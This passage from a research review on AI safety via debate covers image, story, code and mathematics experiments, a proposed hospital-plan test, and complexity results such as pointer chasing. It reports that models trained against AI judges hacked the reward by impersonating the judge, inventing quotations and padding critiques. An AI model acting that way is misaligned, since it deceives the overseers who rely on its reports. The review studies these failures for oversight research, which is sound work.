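| Two turns, last | 94.07% | 93.81% | 75.38% | 75.36% |
| Four turns, asymmetric | 88.91% | 87.90% | 65.47% | 67.85% |
| Four turns, symmetric | 88.29% | 88.12% | 67.54% | 65.96% |
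| Four turns, last | 88.78% | 87.62% | 66.79% | 65.98% |

No debate meaningfully beat the consultant. On digits, the best debate reached 94.07% and the consultant 94.42%. On whitened clothing, the symmetric two-turn debate led by less than one point. On the photographs, a two-turn debate got 45.99% selection accuracy and a consultant with the same amount of search got 44.94%, a difference the researchers estimate isn't statistically significant.

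The judges had mostly learned to believe Alice, which was reasonable because Alice usually told the truth. Alice did so because a judge trained on true labels gives a false claim a lower score whenever the cells show that it is false. Lying still works when 4 cells aren't enough to expose the lie, which is presumably why accuracy on whitened clothing stays about 20 points below that of a network that sees the whole image.

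When the judge did not see Alice's claim, knowing who had revealed which cell helped a lot. On digits, under the asymmetric rule, the judge scored 92.3% with two turns and 85.2% with four, while the shuffled controls scored 87.0% and 73.7%. Consultancy still scored higher, at 95.8%. The researchers warn that the judge may simply have used the information to work out which digit Alice had in mind.

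Two designs failed. Under the symmetric rule, with the claim hidden, judge accuracy fell to about 58%, roughly what random masks give, while Alice named the right digit 88% to 94% of the time. If her digit is strong enough, Bob does best by naming it too, and then neither has a reason to care which cells the judge sees. In a debate about a hospital plan, the equivalent would be both agents declaring the plan sound and quoting passages at random. Irving and colleagues allow the two answers to be the same, so the problem could also arise in their game. The "last" rule is meant to prevent it, since Bob can't cancel the contest by matching her digit before the evidence is shown.

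Training also failed when the judge only had to say whether Alice's claim was correct. With ten of the thirteen judges trained this way, Alice ended up naming the right class about 10% of the time, which is chance. With the best judge, she reached 20.4%. The judges' training loss fell steadily throughout, probably because once Alice's claims are nearly always wrong, a judge can score well by rejecting everything, and then Alice gains nothing by naming the right class. "Is this plan sound?" is also a yes-or-no question, so anyone training a judge on it should check that the judge hasn't learned to answer no every time.

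### Whether the opponent only stops exploitation

The researchers conclude that, with an untrained judge, Bob mostly keeps Alice from choosing the rare masks that fool the judge. On this view, the image experiments show no sign of the extra power that complexity theory predicts from a second player.

In most of the results, debate's lead over the perfect consultant is large where the consultant loses a lot by optimizing, as on whitened digits and whitened clothing, and small where it loses little. Training the judge also removes most of the lead. On whitened clothing, the consultant's selection accuracy rose from 50.6% with the frozen judge to 75.5% with the trained one, while two-turn debate rose from 73.3% to between 75.4% and 76.2%, depending on the rule. An opponent and a better-prepared judge seem to remedy the same weakness. However, the comparison between judges is confounded. The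 trained judge saw Alice's claim and had a slightly different network, and the consultant it faced sampled about 2% of the masks instead of searching all of them, which gave it fewer chances to find a misleading one.

A separate run with trained judges on whitened clothing images avoids the last confound. The consultant scored 73.6% with 324 masks to choose from and 76.6% with 1,296, so more search made it more accurate, the opposite of what happened with the frozen judge. Both scores were well above the 64.6% from averaging random masks. So on these images, even without an opponent, choosing evidence well improves accuracy by about 12 points over random coverage, provided that the judge knows how the evidence was chosen.

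The evidence is weaker on whether longer debates could do better. With trained judges, four turns did far worse than two, and the researchers found no clear explanation. One possible explanation is that the search was too thin. With 6 candidate cells per turn, a player will often not even consider the cell that would refute the other's choice, and the four-turn games covered only 0.09% of the possible sequences of moves. When the researchers computed perfect play against the frozen judge, four turns were about as good as two. The trained-judge results therefore show that debate has no advantage at this budget, but they don't rule out an advantage at a larger one.

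Bob still matters as a safeguard. The trained judges needed the true label of every training image, but a hospital has no large stock of plans with known verdicts, so its judge is probably closer to the frozen kind. Experiments with text agree in part. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found, on a reading task, that language-model judges became more accurate as debaters trained to win, but not as consultants trained to persuade. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where debate helped, it did so mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. In both cases, an opponent seems to limit how far a persuasive agent can mislead a judge who can't fully check it.

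### From cells to sections

How much of this applies to long artifacts depends most on the random baseline. Almost any 4 cells of a handwritten digit give some evidence of which digit it is, so averaging over random masks works well. The researchers point out that random lines from a book would rarely help answer a specific question, and that averaging many such readings might even favour a wrong answer.

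In the hospital plan, only one in 295 windows of four sections contains both section 7 and section 48, which together show that the ward stays open without power. A judge who reads random windows and averages its verdicts would therefore see 294 windows with no sign of this flaw for each one that shows it, and would approve the plan. An agent who knows where to look can improve on that baseline more than it could with images. But the image experiments don't show how much of the gain would come from informed selection and how much from Bob's replies. With the frozen judge, the best-chosen masks did much better than the average over random masks (almost 97% against 72.5% on whitened clothing), but neither the consultant nor the debaters ever got more than 2.9 points above that average.

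The networks are also tiny, and the researchers don't rule out that larger judges could make use of the debate structure on more complex images. The post comes with public code, saved results and a script that recomputes its tables, but it is a single study, and no one else seems to have replicated it so far.

Another limit is that the agents cannot make arguments. In the hospital debate, Bob says why two sections conflict, whereas an agent in these games can only uncover a cell. As a minimal substitute, the researchers added one extra bit to each revealed cell, which the agents could set however they liked. The judges used the bits, but accuracy stayed within about one point of its level without them. The agents used most of the bits to repeat which class Alice had named, which the judge already knew.

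People playing a similar game made much more use of such a channel. In the 2018 paper's cat-or-dog game, human debaters can also talk and draw rectangles. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie successfully in informal play, but left formal tests to future work. Another player reported that the debaters conveyed most of their information with the rectangles, not the pixels.

The 2026 researchers conclude that arguments help a judge who has the evidence but can't work out what follows from it. A judge with unlimited computing power and a narrow window doesn't need them, since it can work out every argument from the evidence it sees. Debate may therefore help most on tasks limited by the judge's reasoning, and less where the judge only lacks evidence. The researchers propose repeating the experiments with models that handle both images and language, and keeping one condition in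 which the debaters may show evidence but not speak.

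## Experiments with stories, code and mathematics

A judge can fail to check an artifact properly because they haven't seen the relevant text, or because they have all of it in front of them but can't work out what follows from it. The hospital's judge, who reads four sections out of sixty, mostly has the first problem. Given a single section full of load calculations for the emergency generators, the same judge would have the second.

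An agent that picks passages can help the first judge by showing text that the judge lacks. It has no new text to show the second judge, but it can still point to the part that matters. Comparing the two judges therefore tests whether debate's benefit comes from the choice of passages. If debate helps only judges who can't see the text, most of the benefit probably does come from that choice. In the 2026 image study, the researchers expected arguments to matter most to the second judge, but in experiments with text, the clearest gains so far have been for the first.

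### Stories the judge has not read

Most of the hidden-text experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. For each question, the researchers keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and they hide the story from the judge. They use old science-fiction stories so that general knowledge doesn't help. They also use only the harder questions, which all readers with unlimited time got right but most readers who had 45 seconds with the story got wrong.

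In 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University, was the first clear success. Nineteen people, 12 of them from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of exact quotation, which the software highlighted as genuine. A consultant had twice the space and argued alone for an answer that was wrong half the time. The judge could stop at any point and received a small penalty for every extra round. Michael and colleagues dropped questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences of the story.

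Judges picked the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, although debates revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to quote a lot because the judge can't trust the consultant's word, while a debater's claim is somewhat more credible if the opponent doesn't refute it. This is the same effect as the covered pixel in the cat-or-dog game.

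When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared, with judges correct 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and kept repeating quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were correct 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. By contrast, dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

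Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear difference with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Each session had three rounds and at most 900 words. The table gives judge accuracy in both studies. The whole-story figures for human judges are estimates.

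| Who argued and who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the whole story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People argued, people judged (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, people judged (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, a model judged (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

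Khan and colleagues then made the agents more or less persuasive, mainly by varying how many versions of an argument they could choose from. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The consultant result matches the image experiments with an untrained judge, where a stronger consultant also did more harm.

All of this depended on software that checked the quotations, and Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only the verified ones. They point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who hasn't read the original couldn't tell.

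Choosing the right quotations was still the hard part. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak case by the honest debater, usually because of badly chosen quotes. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Both protocols therefore depend heavily on informed selection of passages, and in debate the opponent helps mainly by stopping one side from hiding the decisive passage.

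These experiments don't show how much an opponent adds beyond a single honest agent, because neither study included such an agent. The consultants had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, which is a harsh test of passage selection without an opponent. A critic free to report what it found might have done much better.

Neither study tested a judge that read the same amount of text in fixed chunks, either. A 900-word transcript is about a sixth as long as the stories Khan and colleagues used. A judge that read a blindly chosen sixth of the story would probably have done little better than guessing on these questions. But a judge that read the whole story in six chunks, carrying notes forward to the final verdict, might have beaten the debate with only six times as much reading. Any current model could also read the whole story at once, but the story is hidden to simulate a text that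 is too long for that.

Arnesen and colleagues also measured the gain from training debaters to win on a two-answer version of QuALITY, in which the debaters had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. So their result, too, covers only one kind of gap, where the debaters have read something the judge hasn't.

### Judges who have the text

Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The judges were weaker models than the debaters, and the tasks included mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Debate also beat a judge answering alone on the tasks with hidden text, but results on the other tasks were mixed. When the agents could choose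 which answer to defend, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

This seems to be evidence that the benefit comes from selecting passages. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* interprets the older QuALITY experiments in the same way. Debate's advantage weakened when the judge could see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking it better. According to their titles, two of those experiments, both from 2022, found that one-turn or two-turn debates did not help on hard reading questions.

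Some of the weakening has a simpler explanation. The model judge in Khan and colleagues' study scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so no protocol could have added more than 7.5 points. A fair test of debate for the second kind of judge needs questions that stay hard even when the judge can see everything. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a related warning from Kenton and colleagues that access to a hidden text is only one of the advantages a superhuman system would have. It would probably also reason better and know more.

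### Code and puzzles with nothing hidden

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) uses such questions. Its tasks are 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. One copy of a strong model proposes a solution, and another copy says whether it agrees and argues its case. A weaker judge sees the problem and the full solution and decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The proposer never has to argue for something it thinks is false, unlike the consultants in the story experiments.

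Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge that always answers "correct" does badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution independently instead of summarizing what the agents said.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
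| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs but not the last two. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separate these groups. The critic has to be better at recognizing wrong solutions than the judge is alone, and the judge has to treat the critic's statement as something to check. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, so the results don't show which one matters more. With only five pairs, the rule is still only a hypothesis.

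A follow-up on the first pair supports the claim about the critic's advantage. The researchers kept all the transcripts and replaced the judge with the larger model. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy but barely changed under debate (0.833 to 0.837). The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the better judge could do most of the critic's work itself. Simplifying the judge's instructions also roughly halved the gain, to 7.3 points, so part of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the judge worse when it had no critic.

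So debate can help even a judge who has the full text. Here, though, the critic can offer something close to a witness, such as an input on which a faulty program fails or a grid that a puzzle's proposed rule gets wrong. The judge could in principle have found either one, but checking it is much easier than finding it. This is informed selection in a wider sense, where the agent chooses from everything that could be said about the solution rather than from its passages.

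The replies added no measurable benefit. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement, it reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases on the three pairs that benefited from debate. Adding a second consultant did not match the results of debate, so the gain came from independent criticism rather than from more text.

Despite this result, the hospital plan may still need a defender. The critics in this experiment could agree with the solution, weren't rewarded for attacking it, and erred mostly by accepting wrong solutions. Few of their objections were false alarms like Bob's in case (c), so a rebuttal had little to correct. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate might also expose inconsistencies between sections of a piece of writing, but they didn't test this, and their tasks are short enough for the judge to see in full.

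### Training against a weaker judge

Critics behave differently when they are rewarded for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model learns from rewards given by another AI model, the judge. The usual problem is *reward hacking*, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

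The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and did not change during training. In the baseline, Alice solved the problem and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, Bob wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. The same model learned both roles. Only the players' private reasoning was hidden, and Bob decided what to point out. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

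| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge sees Alice's solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Reward from the known right answers, no judge | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. That is only two points, and the analysis overstates its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. The difference was larger after the peak, when the baseline's accuracy fell with further training while debate's stayed level. This matters in practice because, without known answers, nobody can tell when to stop training.

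The baseline's decline was visible in Alice's solutions. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of her solutions did this. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Bob took part, Alice didn't learn these tricks, and the judge's verdicts tracked the right answers for much longer. But the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, so slower learning could explain part of the delay.

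Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left him little room to explain a subtle error. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode them, and by the end he rarely conceded. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of training produces a critic who hacks the judge by default, unless something restrains the players.

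They also tested a much weaker judge, which had to decide without private reasoning and in fewer than fifty words. Bob then routinely invented quotations or claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Adding a reply by Alice made the judge more accurate in the three-turn game than in the two-turn game, which still beat the baseline. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the standard judge, a reply made no difference. These results fit the holiday and nurse examples better than the May experiment does. A defender becomes useful when the critic has a reason to raise false alarms and the judge can't see through them. The quotation checker from the story experiments would have caught some of Bob's inventions without a defender.

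A critic may know the correct verdict but fail to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for judging Alice's solutions correctly, and he learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade.

The study's closest equivalent to fixed chunks was a version of the baseline in which Alice had to write her solution as numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check one step at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary baseline and then fell faster. But the judge could still see all the steps, and the researchers suspect that the format took some of Alice's capacity away from the mathematics. The result is therefore weak evidence about reviewing a finished artifact in chunks.

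### Judges who fall for style

The wrong side can persuade human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story they had not read. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had suspected that person. Each side spoke three times, first presenting facts from the story that favoured its case, then arguing, and finally rebutting the other side without new evidence.

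For each of four stories, the researchers wrote one plain debate as a baseline and 16 altered ones. In the altered debates, one side used a tactic aimed at a known weakness of judges: an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion, a logical fallacy, professional-sounding jargon, or extra length. The study had no comparison group that read the story or heard only one advocate, so it measures the effect of the tactics rather than the value of debate.

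On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so jargon or padding added without this selection would probably have a smaller effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep the tactics that work, so the selection isn't unrealistic.

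The opponent had less chance to respond than in a real debate. The researchers altered each debate by rewriting only the speeches of the side that used the tactic, so nobody could point out a fallacy that appeared only in the altered version. Pointing it out might have helped, since the 30% of participants who correctly identified which side was using a tactic voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

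Accuracy was 63% when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each story, and that side went first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the gap could easily come from two stories being harder. Overall, the judges did about as well as a coin toss, so hearing both sides didn't help them much here.

Most participants explained their choice in writing. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. The first group may just have been more careful readers, but the result fits the story experiments, where the quotations were the part of a debate that a dishonest debater couldn't falsify.

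AI judges have similar weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that they were strongly biased towards a position in the transcript and towards longer arguments. They had the judge read each debate twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time, and imposed strict word limits. The same precautions would take little extra work for the hospital plan, since a judge can quickly read a transcript of a few hundred words twice.

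### Chunks and debate on equal terms

Five of these studies (Michael, Khan, Elasky and Liu, each with colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues in 2026) report no condition in which a judge with the same reading budget reviewed the artifact in fixed chunks. Liu and colleagues compare altered debates with plain ones, and the other four compare debate against no help, one advocate or a bare solution. A comparison on text the length of a novel or a codebase would have to separate the effects of coverage, informed selection and replies, and the hospital plan shows how to set one up.

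The test needs long plans with known flaws, and each flawed plan needs a sound twin that differs by a few words. For the open ward without power, the twin is the version with the power cut in July, which yes/no verdicts on chunks can't tell from the flawed one. There should be four groups of such twins:

- **Local.** One section contradicts itself, like the ward with too few beds.
- **Pairwise.** Two distant sections clash, like the open ward without power.
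- **Many passages.** The stated total is wrong, or sixteen departments wait for each other in a circle.
- **Apparent clash.** Two sections seem to conflict and a third resolves it, as with the nurses. In the twin, the third section is missing and the conflict is real.

A defender should matter most in the last group, which is easy to forget. The experiment would then compare five ways of filling the judge's window.

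| Condition | Who picks the passages | What it adds to the condition above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chunks | Nobody; the judge reads four consecutive sections at a time | – |
| All pairs | Nobody; a schedule works through pairs of distant sections | Coverage of combinations |
| Critic | One agent that has read the plan and reports what it finds | Informed selection |
| Consultancy | One agent that has read the plan and defends an assigned verdict | A possible motive to mislead |
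| Debate | An attacker and a defender | An opponent's replies |

Every condition gets the same number of judge tokens, and the comparison runs at several budgets. At 120,000 words, chunk review covers the plan once, but the pair schedule covers only 5% of the pairs and needs about 3.5 million words to finish. A single debate needs far less than 120,000 words, so the debate condition would use the rest for debates about other alleged flaws. The agents' own reading should be counted separately, because otherwise the comparison would leave out the work of reading the plan.

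Distinguishing 75% accuracy from 85% takes about 250 plans per condition, or 1,000 plans across the four groups. At $5 per million input tokens, the judge's input for all five conditions would cost about $4,000 at the smaller budget and $115,000 at the larger one. The agents' input and all output tokens would add to that. Writing 1,000 believable plans may well be the more expensive part, particularly when flaws are spread over many sections, because such flaws are hard to plant without leaving some local trace.

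The judge should get credit for rejecting a flawed plan only if it also names the right passages, because a judge can reject a bad plan for the wrong reason. Verifying quotations, limiting words and swapping the speaking order would keep known biases from deciding the result. Another condition could stop the debate after the opening statements, as Elasky and colleagues did, to see whether later replies matter.

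If checking all pairs at the full budget matched the critic on pairwise flaws, the only benefit of informed selection would be saving money. If debate beat the critic only on the apparent clashes, the opponent would help only by clearing false alarms. A first run with untrained agents could miss the effects of training, since in the August study the critic's bluffing and the baseline's decline both developed during training. The agents would therefore need a second run on new plans after training against the judge.

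## Flaws spread over many passages: chains, cycles, totals and averages

No debate experiment so far has planted a flaw that can be seen only by reading many passages of a long text together, so the evidence here is mostly mathematical. The hospital plan has four such flaws: the wrong total (d), the circle of waiting departments (e), the trail of definitions (f) and the unsound strategy (g). A judge who reads four sections at a time is likely to miss all of them, but they differ considerably in how easily they can be found once someone can choose the passages or argue about them.

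### Counting the passages a flaw needs

In computer security, rules can be classified by how many examples it takes to show a breach. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a computer system as the set of all its possible runs. A single run can break some rules, such as "never write to the network after reading a file". Other rules take more than one run to break. For example, it takes a pair of runs to break the rule that if two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they must go on looking the same.

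They call a rule *k-safety* if every system that breaks it has a set of at most k partial runs that shows the breach, and extending those runs or adding others cannot undo it. The idea also applies to the hospital plan, with sections in place of runs. The rule "No two sections contradict each other" has k = 2, the trail needs four sections, and the circle needs sixteen. Sections 7 and 31 seem to leave a ward without nurses, but they are not a breach, because section 55 undoes the problem.

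Clarkson and Schneider prove that one can check a k-safety rule by building a larger system, in which each run consists of k runs of the original side by side, and checking the combined runs one at a time. Showing the judge every pair of sections applies this method with k = 2. The plan has 1,770 pairs of sections but about 150 trillion sets of sixteen, which is too many to check this way.

For some rules, no fixed number k of runs is enough to show every possible breach. For example, a system may be forbidden from ever outputting all the shares of a split secret. Each breach involves a finite number of runs, but that number has no upper limit if a secret can have any number of shares. A ban on cycles in plans of any length is similar.

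### Circles

Any fifteen of the sixteen statements are consistent with each other, so a judge that can read four sections at a time could read all 487,635 possible sets of four without finding anything wrong.

Chunk review can find the circle if the reviewer of each chunk reports every statement of the form "X moves only after Y" and a program searches the combined list for circles. With 40 departments there are at most 1,560 such statements, so the reports can be short. But a real circle may mix several kinds of dependence. Radiology may need the new chiller, the chiller a permit, and the permit an inspection that can't start until radiology has left the old building. If the designer asks only about the order in which departments move, the reports will omit the two links that don't involve a department's move.

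A critic that has found the circle can quote the sixteen statements, which at 20 words each come to 320 words. Checking them is not hard for a judge who is willing to read sentences out of context. It becomes hard when the judge needs the surrounding sections to understand the sentences, or when the circle has a thousand links.

Debate handles both cases by repeatedly halving the cycle. The moves are numbered so that each must come before the next. Radiology's move is event 1, the move of the department that waits for radiology is event 2, and so on up to the operating theatres, whose move is event 16 and must come before event 1. Bob, who attacks the plan, claims that the text puts event 1 before event 9 and also puts event 9 before event 1. If both claims were true, nobody could carry out the plan, so Alice has to deny one of them. Bob then splits that claim in the same way.

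| Halving | Bob's two claims | Alice denies | Statements still in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 before 9; 9 before 1 | 1 before 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 before 5; 5 before 9 | 5 before 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 before 7; 7 before 9 | 5 before 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 before 6; 6 before 7 | 6 before 7 | 1 |

Bob now quotes the sentence that requires department 7 to move after department 6. The judge has read eight one-line claims and one section of the plan. If the plan had no circle, at least one of Bob's two claims at each stage would be false. Alice would deny a false claim each time, until Bob had to quote a sentence that doesn't exist.

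The claims have to be about the text. If Bob said only that event 1 comes before event 9, Alice could argue about what the hospital would do in practice, and no passage would settle the dispute.

A circle with 1,000 links takes ten halvings, and one with a million takes twenty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch the same procedure for a computation with exponentially many steps, which the debaters keep halving until their disagreement is about two neighbouring states.

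Alice's replies direct the judge to one half at each stage, which a good choice of passages can't do. Without her, the judge would have to check both halves every time, and so all sixteen statements. The procedure also depends on her playing well. If the plan is sound and she denies a true claim by mistake, Bob can lead the judge to a genuine sentence and win.

### Trails of references

The four sections that change the meaning of "essential services" (3, 19, 33 and 52) would fit in one window, but the reader has to know which four to read. If each section indicates where to look next, a reader who starts at section 3 needs only four look-ups, one after another, while a reader who has to choose all the sections in advance needs many more.

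Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*, works out exactly how many. *Pointer chasing* is the task of following a trail in which each entry gives the location of the next. In his version there are k tables with m entries each, and every entry in one table points to an entry in the next. The reader knows where the trail starts, has to answer a yes/no question about where it ends, and may read in d rounds. A round is a batch of entries that the reader chooses before seeing any of the results of that batch. For d between 1 and k, the smallest number of reads that is always enough is

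(k − d)m + d

The hospital's trail includes one section in each quarter of the plan, and each quarter has fifteen sections. So k is 4 and m is 15, if the reader knows in advance that the trail moves from quarter to quarter.

| Rounds | Sections to read | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (fully adaptive) | 4 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 18 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 32 | 64,000 |
| 1 (fixed list) | 46 | 92,000 |

The reader has to read fourteen more sections for each round it gives up. The best strategy is to follow the trail until the rounds run out and then read every remaining quarter in full.

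To show that no method that requires less reading works, Huseynzade imagines an adversary who makes up the tables while the reader is reading them. Whenever the reader opens the next entry on the trail, the adversary sends the trail to an entry that the reader hasn't opened, if there is one. The adversary also makes every section of a quarter point to a different section of the next. Otherwise, if all fifteen sections in the third quarter pointed to section 52, for example, a reader who had opened them all would know that the trail reaches section 52 without knowing which of the fifteen it passed through.

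Huseynzade, an independent researcher, found the proof with help from the AI system Claude. The proof checker Lean has verified the main theorem, and an exhaustive search of strategies for small tables gave the same numbers. The formula applies to readers who must never be wrong, and the same question for readers who may sometimes err is still open.

The older and better-known result counts bits exchanged between two people. Each holds one of two tables with n entries, and the trail alternates between the tables for k steps. Nisan and Wigderson (1993), in *Rounds in communication complexity revisited*, found an exponential gap between the bits needed with k rounds and with k − 1 rounds, even if the two people may toss coins and sometimes be wrong. *A Tight Lower Bound on Distributed Random Walk Computation* (2011) makes the stronger claim that with k − 1 rounds, they essentially can't do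 better than have one of them send everything.

The stronger wording is not quite right for everyone. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, set out the known bounds, and constant factors are missing from all of them:

| Rounds allowed | Errors allowed | Bits needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k | None | k log n is enough |
| k − 1 | None | At least n − k log n |
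| k − 1 | Up to a third of the time | At least n/k + k; (n/k + k) log n is enough |

Sending everything is therefore optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, for people who must never be wrong. On a long trail, people who accept some errors can send about k times less. They tell each other the entries at 10n/k randomly chosen positions, and if the trail passes through one of these, they skip a round. This doesn't help with the hospital plan, because for a trail of four steps the sample would be larger than the table.

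When n = 1,024, following a four-step trail takes 40 bits, ten per step. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a short proof that if the wrong person has to speak first, two people who must always answer correctly exchange more than n/8 bits, which is 128 here. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) proves that even with no limit on rounds, following the trail step by step uses close to the fewest bits possible.

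Independent chunk reports are written in a single round, so to catch the change in meaning they would have to include every definition and every reference in the plan. That may be practical for a plan with fifty defined terms, but less so for a codebase in which every function is a defined term.

A single critic is enough to follow a trail, but an opponent helps when the trail is too long for the judge's window. Bob can then write down what the term means after each step, and Alice can dispute one step, so that the judge reads only the two sections that step connects. Alice can also point to a side branch that Bob left out, such as a later section that restores intensive care to the list.

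### Totals

Chunk review works best on wrong totals, because the chunks' subtotals can be added together. A critic has a harder time proving this kind of flaw. It can claim that the 1,024 budget lines add up to $47 million, not the $48 million stated in the plan, but the judge can't confirm this without adding up the lines.

In a debate, Alice has to defend the $48 million total. She states one subtotal for lines 1 to 512 and another for lines 513 to 1,024, and the judge checks that they add up to $48 million. Since the lines add up to $47 million, at least one of her subtotals is wrong. Bob points to it, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds she is defending a figure for a single line, which the judge checks against the plan. In all, the judge does ten additions and reads one line. If the stated total were right, Alice could give the true subtotals throughout, and Bob would have no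 wrong subtotal to point to.

The game comes from an example by Irving and colleagues about counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below x and how many below x/2. If the first number is false, she must also be lying about one of the two halves, and Bob says which. They repeat this until the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. This takes 20 rounds for primes up to about a million, and would take 100 for primes up to 2^100. The judge's work stays this small only because the theory puts no limit on the debaters' computation. Both debaters have to know the true counts, and for primes up to 2^100 the best general methods for computing them take on the order of 2^50 steps.

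Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the ten rounds with one exchange. Alice writes out the results of all 1,023 additions at once, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's ten-bit pointer and checks that addition. Alice writes far more than she would in the halving game, but the judge doesn't read most of it.

They also show that a judge can't do much better than this. Suppose the judge reads ℓ bits one at a time, and each bit determines where it looks next. Across all possible runs, such a judge could look in fewer than 2^ℓ places. If the right answer depends on all n bits of the input, every one of them must be among those places, so ℓ has to be at least log2 n. Letting the judge toss coins and sometimes be wrong saves at most about three bits. They list as an open problem whether debates between real language models come anywhere near these numbers.

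This is unnecessary for an ordinary budget, since a spreadsheet can add up 1,024 lines. The halving game would be more useful for counting items that each need judgement, such as how many of the plan's evacuation routes are adequate. But the verdict on the whole plan may then depend on the judge's opinion of one route, and Bob will steer the debate towards the most doubtful one.

### Averages and weak evidence

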